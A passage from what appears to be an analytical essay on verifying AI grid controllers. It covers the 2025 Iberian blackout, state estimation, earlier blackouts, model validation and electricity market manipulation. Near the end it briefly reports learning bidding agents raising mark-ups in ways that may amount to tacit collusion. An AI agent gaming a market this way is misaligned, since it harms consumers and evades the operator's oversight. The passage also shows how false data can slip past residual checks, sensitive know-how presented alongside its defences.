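Many plants also had protection settings that disconnected them too readily. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply with requirements. Some plants tripped without the delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

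Finally, neither the grid operator nor the local network operators could monitor most solar installations below 1 MW. Data from two inverter manufacturers show rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. These disconnections account for part of a 317 MW increase in local networks' demand on the transmission grid.

### Who was responsible

The panel did not assign liability. Its 49 members came from grid operators and regulators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists staff from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, and from the CNMC, the Spanish regulator that is now investigating Red Eléctrica, among the members.

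According to Enlit's summary, the Spanish government's inquiry found oscillations, too little voltage control capacity and "apparently improper" disconnections, and ruled out a cyberattack. Red Eléctrica (2025) said its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the dynamic control that some generators were required to provide. The large power companies blame Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association said the operator had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite earlier warnings about voltage.

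These accounts are compatible. Red Eléctrica decided how many conventional plants to keep running for voltage control, and some of those plants provided less of it than Red Eléctrica expected. The slow approval of new rules also contributed. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage control from renewables and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the requirements. The revised procedure came fully into force on 17 March 2026, according to trade associations quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

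The CNMC opened its first proceedings in April 2026. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* reports 56 proceedings. Three of them allege very serious infringements, one by Red Eléctrica and two by companies that run nuclear plants. The nuclear industry's association says the nuclear cases are unrelated to the blackout. Red Eléctrica's *Alegaciones al expediente sancionador de la CNMC* (2026) denies any infringement, asks the CNMC to close the case and alleges that the regulator has a conflict of interest.

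There has been no final ruling. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines. They are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported in October that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

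### Would a verified controller have caught it?

A checker that tested every Spanish dispatch plan that morning against the N-1 rule and the 435 kV limit would probably have approved the plan in force at 12:32, since the operators' calculations found the grid secure. A stricter limit of 420 kV would not have changed that, because the transmission voltage at Granada was below 420 kV when the transformer tripped. The specification needed a limit on the voltage at each plant's relay.

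Official criteria for serious incidents would not have given a warning either. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, Spanish voltages were more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the classification counts only excursions longer than 30 seconds. None of the earlier oscillations met its criteria.

With a better specification, the answer differs by cause:

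| Cause | Could verification have caught it? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 435 kV | Yes, if the specification required a margin below every relay setting | Specification |
| Fixed power factor | Yes, if the model included sudden reductions in output | Available controls |
| Weak support from conventional plants | Not by a proof that assumed compliance, but a runtime monitor could have detected the shortfall | Model |
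| Manually switched reactors | Yes, by showing that they had to be connected in advance | Available controls |
| Misaligned protection settings | Only with the actual settings, or safe bounds on them | Model |
| Unseen small generators | Only with a cautious bound on how many would disconnect | Model |

The screening method in *The Iberian Blackout* is close to the verifier this would require. For each event on a list, such as a plant trip or a drop in output, it bounds the voltage at every plant's relay for the next second or two. If no other relay can reach its trip setting, the method certifies that the event will not cause another plant to trip. On four test grids, it certified 122 of 185 events, and detailed simulation confirmed that all 122 were safe.

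The paper also tests its method on a version of its 2,000-bus grid modified to resemble Spain's before the blackout. The method flagged the reduction in renewable output as dangerous before it happened, along with 45 of the 73 other events on the list. An operator who received that many warnings would need to move the whole grid to a safer state, because guarding against each event separately would be impractical. The test is good evidence that the mechanism could be detected in advance, but the researchers already knew which mechanism to look for.

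The method also needs data that Spain's operator often lacked. The 122 certificates assumed exact measurements at the relays. A small measurement error reduced the number to 110, and using measurements from the transmission side only reduced it to zero. An uncertainty in the relay settings of 1% of nominal voltage removed every certificate on two of the test grids and all but one on a third. On the real grid, where many settings differed from the rules, the checker would probably return "insufficient data". Refusing to certify is the safe response, but if it happened every day, the grid would always run on its expensive backup plan. The operator would then have to obtain the settings or ignore the checker.

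Even with the right settings, the calculated voltages could have been wrong. The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, and the panel's static models, built with hindsight, reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of this. A valid proof based on such a model could still have missed most of the rise.

A warning is also useful only if equipment can respond in time. On the test grids, 60 events were predicted to push at least one more relay to its setting. For 34 of them, the method found a fast response that prevented further trips within one second. In six of those 34 cases, plants tripped later, and a longer calculation was needed to find a sufficient response. In most of the other 26 cases, the voltage jumped past a relay setting before any device could respond. Manually switched reactors contributed nothing within one second.

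A verified controller would therefore have had to act earlier. It would have had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and 12:32, enough to connect reactors and perhaps to limit how quickly renewable plants could change their output. It would have needed the authority to do both. Starting more conventional plants would generally have taken longer, so that decision belonged in the previous day's commitment plan.

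Much of what the panel recommended requires no AI, including automatic reactor switching, voltage control by renewable plants, checks on protection settings and a 420 kV limit in Spain. In the 2,000-bus simulation, putting the renewable plants in voltage control mode was enough to prevent every plant trip. Verification could still have helped by showing, before the blackout, which of these measures the grid needed to stay safe.

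### Dalrymple's early reading

In June 2025, while the investigation was still open, Dalrymple reported that experts at Spain's grid operator thought the blackout was probably related to fluctuations in renewable energy and "subsequent problems in grid synchronization". He suggested that AI could help by managing storage better and keeping renewable plants from destabilising the grid's frequency.

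The panel's findings support part of this. Renewable output fell just before the cascade, and Iberia lost synchronism. But the fall mattered mainly because it removed reactive power absorption, and the loss of synchronism came after the overvoltage trips. Better charging schedules would have addressed active power, which was not the main problem. The batteries' inverters could have helped by absorbing reactive power if they had been set to control voltage.

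Dalrymple was right that the final stage of the blackout was too fast for human operators. But one of his example safety requirements is "never let voltage drop below X level". A controller with only this lower limit on voltage would not have been required to intervene while the voltage rose.

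## How well measurements and models match the real grid

A verifier for any grid needs the present state, the numbers that describe the equipment, and equations for everything that can affect the result. Spain's operator lacked some of each in 2025. In the three-bus triangle, bus 1 sends 300 MW to bus 3, and the direct line carries 200 MW of it. If a faulty meter leads the operator to believe the line carries 160 MW, the *state* is wrong. If the line's reactance is 20% lower than the records show, a *parameter* is wrong, and the line carries 214 MW. If the model omits a relay that disconnects the line when the voltage jumps, an *equation* is missing. More meters help correct a wrong state and, over time, a wrong parameter, but they can't reveal a missing equation until something triggers the behaviour it describes.

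### Estimating the present state

Control rooms receive new readings every few seconds, but each reading contains some error and many points have no meter. *State estimation* calculates the voltages and angles that best fit the readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual method, weighted least squares. If $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ the value it should have in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ the meter's typical error, the estimate $\hat{x}$ is the state that minimises

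$$J(x) = \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

A meter with half the typical error gets four times the weight. In the DC model the readings are linear in the state, $z = Hx + e$, where $e$ is the error, and the estimate has an explicit formula:

$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z,$$

where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\sigma_i^2$.

The triangle has two unknown angles, measured relative to bus 3. Suppose it has three flow meters, each with a typical error of 5 MW. Because the lines are identical, the flow on the direct line must equal the sum of the flows on the two detour lines. The meters read 206 MW on the direct line and 98 and 99 MW on the detour, a mismatch of 9 MW. Spreading the mismatch evenly across the three readings gives estimates of 203, 101 and 102 MW.

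The differences between the readings and the estimate are called *residuals*. Here each is 3 MW, so $J$ is 1.08. If meter errors are independent and Gaussian, and the network has one more reading than unknowns, $J$ exceeds 6.63 in 1% of cases. An operator who uses that threshold gets an alarm when the mismatch exceeds about 22 MW. With an estimate every five minutes, the operator also gets about three false alarms a day.

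Suppose the direct line's meter fails and reads 260 MW. The mismatch rises to 63 MW and the test detects the error, but three meters aren't enough to identify the faulty one, because all three residuals are 21 MW. A fourth meter on the generator at bus 1, reading 302 MW, would identify it, because the remaining readings agree to within 7 MW only when the direct line's reading is left out. Transmission networks often have enough spare meters for this, unlike most local networks.

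### A wrong switch position

The matrix $H$ depends on which lines are in service. Control room software works this out from the reported positions of switches. Suppose the line from bus 1 to bus 2 has opened, but the software still shows it as closed. All 300 MW now flows through the direct line, so the meters read 300, 0 and 0 MW. The estimator spreads the mismatch evenly and returns 200, 100 and 100 MW, the same flows as before the line opened.

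The residual test fails by a wide margin, but the result looks like three bad meters when the real fault is one wrong switch position. If bus 1 were sending only 20 MW, the mismatch would be 20 MW and the test would pass. The operator would then be relying on a detour that no longer existed, and any N-1 calculation that included the detour would be wrong.

### Errors that fit the equations

The residual test checks only whether the readings are consistent with each other and with the model. Liu and colleagues proved that some errors leave the residuals unchanged. If the errors in the readings have the form $a = Hc$ for some vector $c$, the estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and

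$$(z + a) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

In the triangle, suppose that an error lowers the readings on the direct line and on the line from bus 1 to bus 2 by 40 MW each, to 166 and 58 MW, while the third stays at 99 MW. The mismatch is still 9 MW, so the test still passes, but the estimate for the direct line falls to 163 MW. If that line's limit is 180 MW, a checker would accept this state as safe while the line was carrying 200 MW.

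Liu and colleagues studied deliberate attacks, which they call *false data injection*, and demonstrated the effect on simulated networks of up to 300 buses. They note that an attacker would have to know the network's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and be able to alter meter readings. Their proof uses the DC model, but *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests can also miss false readings that satisfy the full AC equations, and concludes that operators need other defences.

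One defence is to protect some of the meters. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews methods for choosing which meters to protect when resources are limited, though several of these methods cover only the DC model. In the triangle, protecting any two meters is enough, because two correct readings determine both angles and any large error in the third reading shows up as a mismatch. A larger network needs at least as many protected readings as unknowns, possibly thousands, and they must be in suitable places.

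Independent measurements also help. *Phasor measurement units* use a shared clock, usually from satellites, to measure voltage angles directly. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work that used these units to cross-check readings that could not be cross-checked before. The extra readings are much less useful if they reach the control room through the same equipment as the others, because one fault or intruder could then corrupt both sets.

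Operators can also check whether the estimated state is plausible. In the example with two low readings, the estimate implies that bus 2 is producing 41 MW, although it has no generator. It also implies that bus 1 has cut its output by 80 MW since the previous estimate, which the operator can compare with the instructions sent to the generator. Checks on the rate of change catch sudden errors better than gradual ones, because the readings from a meter that is slowly losing calibration may change no faster than demand does.

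### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Ordinary mistakes can also leave control room operators without reliable information about the grid. On 14 August 2003 a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two software problems that occurred that afternoon.

MISO, which coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, usually ran its state estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a large mismatch because its model showed a line in service that was out. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the automatic runs to investigate the problem, and he forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch.

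Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped at 14:02 and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, so the engineer kept trying to solve the model on that assumption until a phone call at 15:29 corrected the mistake. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

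The loss of Stuart–Atlanta did not significantly affect flows in northern Ohio, where the blackout started. It mattered only because it stopped the estimator from solving. Without a valid estimate, MISO could not run the N-1 calculations that would have shown how vulnerable northern Ohio had become.

FirstEnergy, the utility in that area, kept receiving valid measurements, but its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The main server failed at 14:41 and passed the stalled program to its backup, which failed 13 minutes later. IT staff received automatic pages and restarted the main server, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. For over an hour nobody in the control room realised that the system had failed, and operators discounted outside warnings because these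 conflicted with their own outdated information. The grid there was no longer N-1 secure after a 345 kV line tripped at 15:05, but FirstEnergy did not know about the trip and did not routinely run N-1 calculations.

MISO's failure would have been easier for an automated controller to handle, because the estimator visibly failed to produce an acceptable solution. A verifier can't certify a plan without a valid state, so the controller would have switched to its backup. FirstEnergy's alarm failure was more dangerous because an absence of alarms can mean either that the grid is normal or that the alarm system is broken. FirstEnergy's system lacked the usual remedy, which is for the software to send a regular signal that it is working, so that a missing signal triggers an alarm.

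NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, rather than to events such as a failed alarm processor. A verified controller would still depend on people to connect every line's status to the model and to switch the estimator back on after maintenance.

### The outage that the model could not reproduce

On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Lines had sagged into trees and generators at the McNary dam had tripped before power flows between regions began to oscillate. By the end, the damping was −7.62%, so each swing was about 62% larger than the one before.

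In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the outage's sequence of events with the standard model that utilities used for planning and operation. In the simulation, the oscillations died away, voltages did not decline as they had on the real grid, and frequency fell only 60% as far. An operator who relied on the model would have concluded that the grid could survive the disturbance.

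The engineers had to make five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

| Part of the grid | Standard model | Corrected model | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to southern California | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with detailed controls, which joined in the oscillations | Missing equations |
| Automatic generation control | Left out | Raised output at three hydro plants, which put more load on stressed lines | Missing equations |
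| Large steam turbines | Responded when frequency fell | No response during the event | Wrong response setting |
| Voltage control on the lower Columbia River | Left out plant-level controls and limiters | Included controls that restricted reactive power | Missing equations |
| Demand in the Northwest and Canada | Constant current | Included motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps | Missing equations |

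The first four changes left the simulated oscillations better damped than the real ones, so the engineers adjusted the demand model to improve the match. With all five changes, the simulated damping at the end was −6.35%, close to the recorded value. The adjustment was reasonable because nobody had measured how much of the demand came from motors, but it makes the final agreement weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it appears.

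Operators could no longer trust the power limits calculated with the old model. According to NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010), they cut the limit on the main alternating-current connection between Oregon and California from 4,800 to 3,200 MW, and required validation studies before restoring it. Getting the model to reproduce the outage took about a year and a half. The western reliability council also required tests of every generator above 10 MW. Engineers found that some plants had a different type of voltage control from the one in the model, and that some stabilisers included in the model were out of service. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the plants then had to update their test results every five years.

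Later events exposed further errors. An oscillation in August 2000 led engineers to correct the stabiliser data. In 2001 engineers switched off automatic generation control across the whole western grid, deliberately disconnected generators at two dams, and found that many thermal plants in the south did not respond to low frequency. During a disturbance in June 2004, the model predicted frequency reasonably well but overestimated the Palo Verde nuclear plant's reactive power output by nearly 50%. Engineers had tuned the share of motors in the demand model to match the oscillations of 1996 and 2000, but the tuned model predicted instant voltage recovery after faults in which real air conditioners stalled and kept voltage low for seconds.

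In 2013 slides for NASPI, a North American initiative on phasor measurement, Kosterev acknowledged that engineers can tune demand models to reproduce past events, but said such models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail". Even an accurate model becomes outdated. In *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (2013), Allen and Kosterev recommend regularly comparing models with measurements because discrepancies that seem insignificant on their own can add up.

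### What the standards require

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (February 2026) distinguishes *model verification*, which compares a model's structure and settings with the equipment's documents, from *model validation*, which compares the model's simulated behaviour with measurements. Neither is a mathematical proof. One of the approved standards requires planners to compare their models of the whole system with the system's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, both in steady conditions and during a disturbance.

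Another standard, MOD-026-2, covers individual plants. Its August 2025 draft, NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), requires owners to compare their model with one voltage event and one frequency event, either recorded or staged, and to list any settings they can't verify. For solar farms, wind farms and batteries, owners must also compare a detailed electromagnetic model of the inverter with results from hardware tests of large disturbances, or document why they can't obtain those results. After a change to hardware, firmware or settings that alters a plant's response, the owner has 180 days to send an updated model, during which a controller that acts every five minutes would make 51,840 decisions.

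Older plants are exempt from supplying the detailed model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six North American grid operators objected that they could not study their networks properly without these models. FERC kept the exemption because owners would have to stress-test their plants to build the models, and the tests could endanger the grid. It expects the number of exempt plants to be limited and notes that planners can use generic models instead. Generic models with borrowed settings may be adequate for planning, but they are a weak basis for a proof.

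The plant standard took effect on 1 April 2026, but according to Perez (2026), *MOD-026-2 Updates*, owners' main duties become binding only in April 2029, and owners will normally resubmit models every ten years. An owner who changed a plant's response in November 2026 would have until April 2029 to update the model under this standard, though Texas rules might require it sooner. *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, by Texas RE, which enforces reliability standards in Texas, describes mismatches between inverter models and real behaviour as an ongoing risk.

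The European Union's 2016 network code for generators leaves more to each grid operator's discretion. Owners of larger plants must supply simulation models on request, check them against compliance test results, and provide recordings if the operator wants to compare the models with measured behavior. Operators can ask for repeat tests on a schedule they choose or after equipment at a plant changes.

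### What a passed test shows

A model that passes validation has reproduced particular events, which may have been mild. NERC's draft accepts a frequency deviation of 0.04 Hz on the eastern grid as a validation event. In the British power cut of August 2019, frequency fell by 1.2 Hz, thirty times as far. Protection that acts only on large deviations does nothing at 0.04 Hz, so even a perfect match to such a small event provides no evidence that the model represents that protection correctly.

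Different models can also fit the same measurement. In the frequency formula, a grid with 200 GVA·s of inertia and a ten-second response has the same lowest frequency as one with 120 GVA·s and a six-second response. Both models would pass a test that compared only the lowest frequency. But frequency initially falls about two thirds faster in the second grid, which could determine whether small generators disconnect.

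Optimisers can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions. In dispatch, if a model underestimates the flow on one line and overestimates it on another, the cheapest plan tends to use the apparent spare capacity on the first. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong in the states that the optimiser chooses.

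NERC's 2010 paper treats model validity as a matter of engineering judgement rather than pass or fail. This makes sense for planning studies, where an engineer can allow for a model's known weaknesses. A proof checker can account for those weaknesses only if someone has expressed them as bounds.

### Widening a model to fit the record

*Conformance checking* is one way to obtain such bounds. Engineers give each uncertain quantity a range, so that the model predicts a reachable set for each recorded disturbance. They then check whether every measurement lies inside the corresponding set. If one doesn't, they widen the ranges just enough for the set to include it and repeat the safety proof with the new ranges.

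The one-area model in the reachability example has 100 to 125 GVA·s of inertia. It predicts that after a loss of 1 GW, before the batteries respond, frequency falls at 0.20 to 0.25 Hz per second. Suppose the operator has recorded three such losses, with rates of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.28 Hz per second. The rate of 0.28 is outside the predicted range, so the model does not conform to the recordings.

Extending the inertia range down to 89 GVA·s would make it fit the recording. The largest frequency drop after a loss of 1.8 GW then rises from 0.34 to 0.38 Hz, which is still within the 0.4 Hz limit, so the proof succeeds. But the recording also fits the original inertia range if the fault disconnected 120 MW of small generators as well. The 1.8 GW loss could then become 1.92 GW, more than the batteries' 1.8 GW, and frequency could pass the limit after about two seconds. Unless the operator finds out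 which explanation is right, it has to allow for both, and the proof then fails.

Neither change accounts for behaviour that is missing from the recordings. For example, a solar farm that trips when the voltage angle jumps by 15 degrees may stay connected in a hundred recordings of 10-degree jumps, so a margin based on those recordings won't include the trip.

Statistics can put only a loose upper bound on the risk of such surprises. If $n$ independent disturbances all stay inside the predicted set, an operator can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one leaving it is below about $3/n$. For thirty disturbances, that bound is about 10%. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing 99% safety over a year requires an error rate of about one in ten million per five-minute step. Establishing that rate from records alone would take about 30 million error-free steps, or 285 years,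 during which the grid would have to stay the same.

Engineers can partly fill the gap with physical limits. For example, a fault that isolates one substation can't disconnect more generation than is connected there. Bounds like this are cautious and can be expensive, but they hold even if nobody has observed the worst case.

### What a runtime monitor can add

A runtime monitor can detect some model errors as they happen. For example, if the widened model allows frequency to fall by at most 0.28 Hz per second after a 1 GW loss, but it falls at 0.30 Hz per second, the proof no longer applies and the monitor can switch to the backup.

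The monitor can also check whether readings are recent, whether the estimator has solved, and whether a line that the software shows as open is carrying power. Checks like these would have flagged both software failures in 2003 within minutes, although someone would still have had to find the wrong line status.

Some errors become visible too late. A hidden relay setting has no effect on measurements until the relay trips, and in Spain the final cascade took only seconds. Switching to the backup also won't help if it relies on the same faulty model. If the monitor uses the same meters as the estimator, readings that are wrong but consistent with each other will mislead both, so the monitor needs some measurements of its own.

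## Strategic bidding and market manipulation

Meter errors are mostly accidental, but companies may deliberately misstate the prices and operating limits they submit, because they profit when the operator relies on the false figures. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) describes the standard dispatch calculation, which takes each generator's cost to be whatever the generator declares. A proof that a plan is the cheapest therefore shows only that it is the cheapest at the declared costs.

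In the two-generator city, A can deliver only 300 of the 380 MW, so B has to supply 80 MW whatever it charges. Suppose B produces power at £60 per megawatt-hour but declares £200, and the operator pays each generator its declared price. The dispatch stays the same, but the bill rises from £10,800 to £22,000 an hour. The certificate still works, because $200 \times 380 - 180 \times 300$ is £22,000 and no plan can cost less at the declared prices.

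### Market power and its uses

Because nobody else can supply the last 80 MW, B has *market power*, the ability to profit by moving the price away from the competitive level.

*Withholding* means offering less than a plant could profitably supply, either by declaring capacity unavailable or by pricing it out of the market. A company with 1,000 MW of capacity and running costs of £40/MWh earns £10,000 an hour above those costs when the market price is £50/MWh. If holding back 200 MW pushes the price to £70/MWh, the company earns £24,000 an hour above running costs from the remaining 800 MW.

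A *false declaration* misstates what a plant can do. If B declares a minimum output of 120 MW instead of 50, the solver must cut A to 260 MW, and the hour costs £12,400 even at honest prices. This has happened in Britain. Ofgem's *EDF Energy (Thermal Generation) Limited agrees to pay £6 million* describes a company that frequently inflated its plants' minimum output between 2017 and 2020 and admitted to an inadvertent breach. Ofgem's *ESB Independent Generation Trading Limited and Carrington Power Limited agree to pay* reports that similar data from another plant led the operator to buy more energy than it needed.

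*Constraint gaming* exploits a bottleneck in the network. According to Ofgem, a plant in Britain that the operator turns down can still sell its power as if it were generating. Its bid is the price it will pay to buy the energy back. Suppose a plant behind a bottleneck sells 100 MW in the wholesale market at £60 per MWh, knowing that the operator will have to turn it down, and bids £10 per MWh. Each hour, it collects £6,000, pays £1,000 and earns £5,000 without generating.

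If fuel would have cost the plant £50 per megawatt-hour, generating would have earned it only £1,000, and the other £4,000 comes from the bottleneck. A plant with fuel costs of £70 would lose money generating at a price of £60, but it can earn the same £5,000 if it is turned down. More plants then sell power behind the bottleneck, and the operator has to turn down more generation. The main risk to the £70 plant is that the bottleneck clears and it has to generate at a loss.

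### California and Enron

During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, traders at the energy company Enron collected payments for relieving congestion without relieving any. In a scheme they called Death Star, they scheduled power in a loop, so no power moved. The schedule ran in the direction that would ease a congested line, then back to its starting point over lines outside the grid operator's control.

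Enron's lawyers described the schemes in memos, which FERC published in 2002. The head of Enron's western trading desk pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud that year. In 2005 Enron settled with western states and utilities for about $1.5 billion, though most of that was claims on a bankrupt company. Drought, scarce generating capacity and badly designed market rules also raised prices, so manipulation explains only part of the crisis.

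### JPMorgan's twelve strategies

After Enron, Congress gave FERC broad powers against market manipulation. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how a JPMorgan subsidiary made money from old gas plants that were usually too expensive to run.

The first of JPMorgan's twelve strategies relied on the Californian operator's guarantee to pay the difference if it committed a plant and market prices didn't cover the plant's bid. The rules let plants bid up to twice their estimated cost for their minimum output, so JPMorgan bid about $90 per megawatt-hour when market prices averaged $30 to $35. For output above the minimum, it bid −$30, which meant it offered to pay the operator to take the power. A plant that offers 90 MW at $90 and another 110 MW at −$30 has an average price of $24, which looks cheap.

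The software accepted such bids a day ahead. JPMorgan then bid slightly above the going price in the real-time market, so the operator often turned the plants down to their minimum. When this happened, the plants did not produce the cheap energy that had won the award, and the operator owed $90 for the rest. On 22 September 2010, one unit lost $34,605 at market prices but made $125,382 after the guarantee payment.

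Another strategy worked because the software optimised one day at a time. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of one day and, once it had the award, $999 for the first two hours of the next. The plants could not stop instantly, so the operator paid $999 while they ramped down, although market prices were about $12. A verifier that checks each plan separately would miss this too, because each day's award is correct for that day's bids.

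In the Midwest, JPMorgan changed a plant's minimum run time from 4 hours to 20 after winning an award. The change would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 of gas. The software would have applied the new run time, but a human operator overrode it.

### British cases

Ofgem's *Final Notice Regarding the Imposition of a Financial Penalty* (2020) concerns InterGen, which owned three gas power stations. On four mornings in 2016, InterGen told the grid operator that plants would stop around noon, although it had contracts to supply power that evening and had not bought enough elsewhere to meet them. The operator paid InterGen to keep the plants running until the evening peak. InterGen then said the plants would run through the peak after all.

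A more recent case involved frequency security. Ofgem's *Notice of Decision to Impose a Financial Penalty* (2023) covers South Humber Bank, a 1,350 MW gas-fired power station owned by EP SHB. If a fault had disconnected the station when grid inertia was low, frequency could have fallen fast enough to trip small generators as well, as happened in August 2019. The grid operator's only practical remedy was to reduce the station's output.

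From October 2019 to May 2021, EP SHB regularly bid £0, so when the operator turned it down, it kept both its sales revenue and its unburned fuel. Most gas plants paid the operator for the fuel they saved. EP SHB also began running the station for longer stretches, including overnight, which was one reason the operator had to turn it down so often. The operator accepted 2.9 terawatt-hours of its bids, more than from any other generator in Britain.

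The Beatrice offshore wind farm later paid even more for charging too much to reduce its output, bringing the total from five such cases since the start of 2023 to £78.2 million.

The legal status of these cases differs:

| Case | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits | Settlement; admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations |
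| InterGen | £24.5 million penalty and £12.8 million restitution | Formal finding of market manipulation, which the company admitted |
| EP SHB | £23.63 million | Formal finding of a licence breach, with no evidence of intent; the company admitted an inadvertent breach |
| Beatrice | £33.14 million | Admitted a breach it considered unintentional; Ofgem closed the case without formal enforcement |

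Claims that wind farms overstate their output have weaker support. Bloomberg found that 40 of 121 British wind farms overstated their output by 10% or more, according to Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce's *Ofgem opens investigation into windfarm behaviour*. City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions* puts the alleged cost at nearly £51 million since 2018. These findings come from a news organisation, and Ofgem's case against Beatrice was about its prices rather than overstated output.

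### Caps and licence conditions

A price cap limits the damage, but bidders can still bid up to it. JPMorgan's $90 bids were at the permitted maximum. Setting a tighter cap requires knowing each plant's costs well, and a cap that is too tight discourages investment in plants that the grid needs for only a few hours a year.

Britain's Inflexible Offers Licence Condition, introduced in October 2023, targets a tactic similar to InterGen's. It bars slow-starting plants from making an excessive profit on offers made after they withdraw a plan to generate during the operating day, which starts at 5 a.m. Ofgem (2025) found that the average margin over fuel and carbon costs on these offers fell by about 80% on days with tight supply, saving £17 million over two winters.

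The condition doesn't cover plants that declare before 5 a.m. that they won't run. On 8 January 2025, two gas plants that had done so received between £2,900 and £5,750 per megawatt-hour to stay on for the evening peak, without breaking any rule. Ofgem had considered a broader condition but feared it would discourage plants from returning quickly from an outage. The tactic is also riskier a day ahead. When many plants tried it on 22 January, supply improved and they earned considerably less than plants that had sold their power in advance.

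### Paying for truthful bids

Market designers can also try to remove the incentive to lie. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism pays each generator the amount by which its presence reduces the cost of running the others. Suppose a third generator, C, could supply the city's last 80 MW at £90. Without B, those 80 MW would cost £7,200, so B receives that amount. B's declared price affects whether it runs but not how much it receives, so B can't gain by declaring a price other than its true £60.

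The mechanism works badly where market power is greatest. Without C, the alternative to B would be to cut off 80 MW of demand. Lost supply is valued at £20,000 per megawatt-hour, so B would receive £1.6 million an hour. The mechanism is also open to collusion, since C can raise B's payment to £16,000 by declaring £200.

It also needs almost exact optimisation, because each payment is the difference between two large totals. If a national dispatch costs £1 million an hour, a proof that it is within 1% of the cheapest leaves the lowest possible cost uncertain by up to £10,000, more than B's entire £7,200.

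### Modelling the bidders and monitoring them

Before adopting a market rule, an operator could look for ways to manipulate it profitably, much as a verifier looks for counterexamples. A *bi-level model* maximises one bidder's profit, subject to the operator solving its dispatch problem with the figures that bidder submits. Replacing the dispatch problem with its optimality conditions produces a single problem with on-off variables, which commercial solvers can handle.

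Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this method requires full knowledge of the market and of rivals' bids, and covers only one strategic bidder. To include several, researchers often let each bidder in turn choose its best response to the others. If the bids stop changing, the result approximates a Nash equilibrium, in which no bidder gains by changing only its own bid, though real bidders may behave differently.

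That leaves monitoring after the event. Ofgem can impose unlimited fines for manipulating wholesale markets, but enforcement is slow. EP SHB's £0 bids began in October 2019, Ofgem first asked about them in April 2021, and the penalty came in December 2023. Monitoring also depends on what companies disclose. Ofgem's *Publication of inside information under REMIT Article 4* (2026) criticises companies that treat 100 MW as an official threshold for publishing outages, a practice that left some units of up to 99 MW with no means of publishing theirs.

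Operators can fix loopholes as they find them, but JPMorgan's bidding prompted five rule changes in two years, and the bank began ten of its strategies while FERC was already investigating. FERC holds that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", so it judges fraud by all the circumstances of a case. That is sensible law, but a verifier can't check a plan against such an open-ended standard.

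### Agents that learn to bid

FERC's enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan could usually predict its awards because it had tested how the market software responded. Learning agents do this kind of testing automatically.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained four such agents on a simulated seven-bus market. Each agent controlled one generator, chose how steeply its price rose above its true cost, and saw its own profit and the price at every bus. Nobody told the agents to collude. The researchers ran 18 versions of the market with different demand, costs and line limits, each for 100,000 rounds. Mark-ups were generally modest without line limits and substantially higher with them.

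High prices alone don't prove *tacit collusion*, in which companies keep prices up without any agreement. The researchers therefore picked three suspicious cases and ran three tests:

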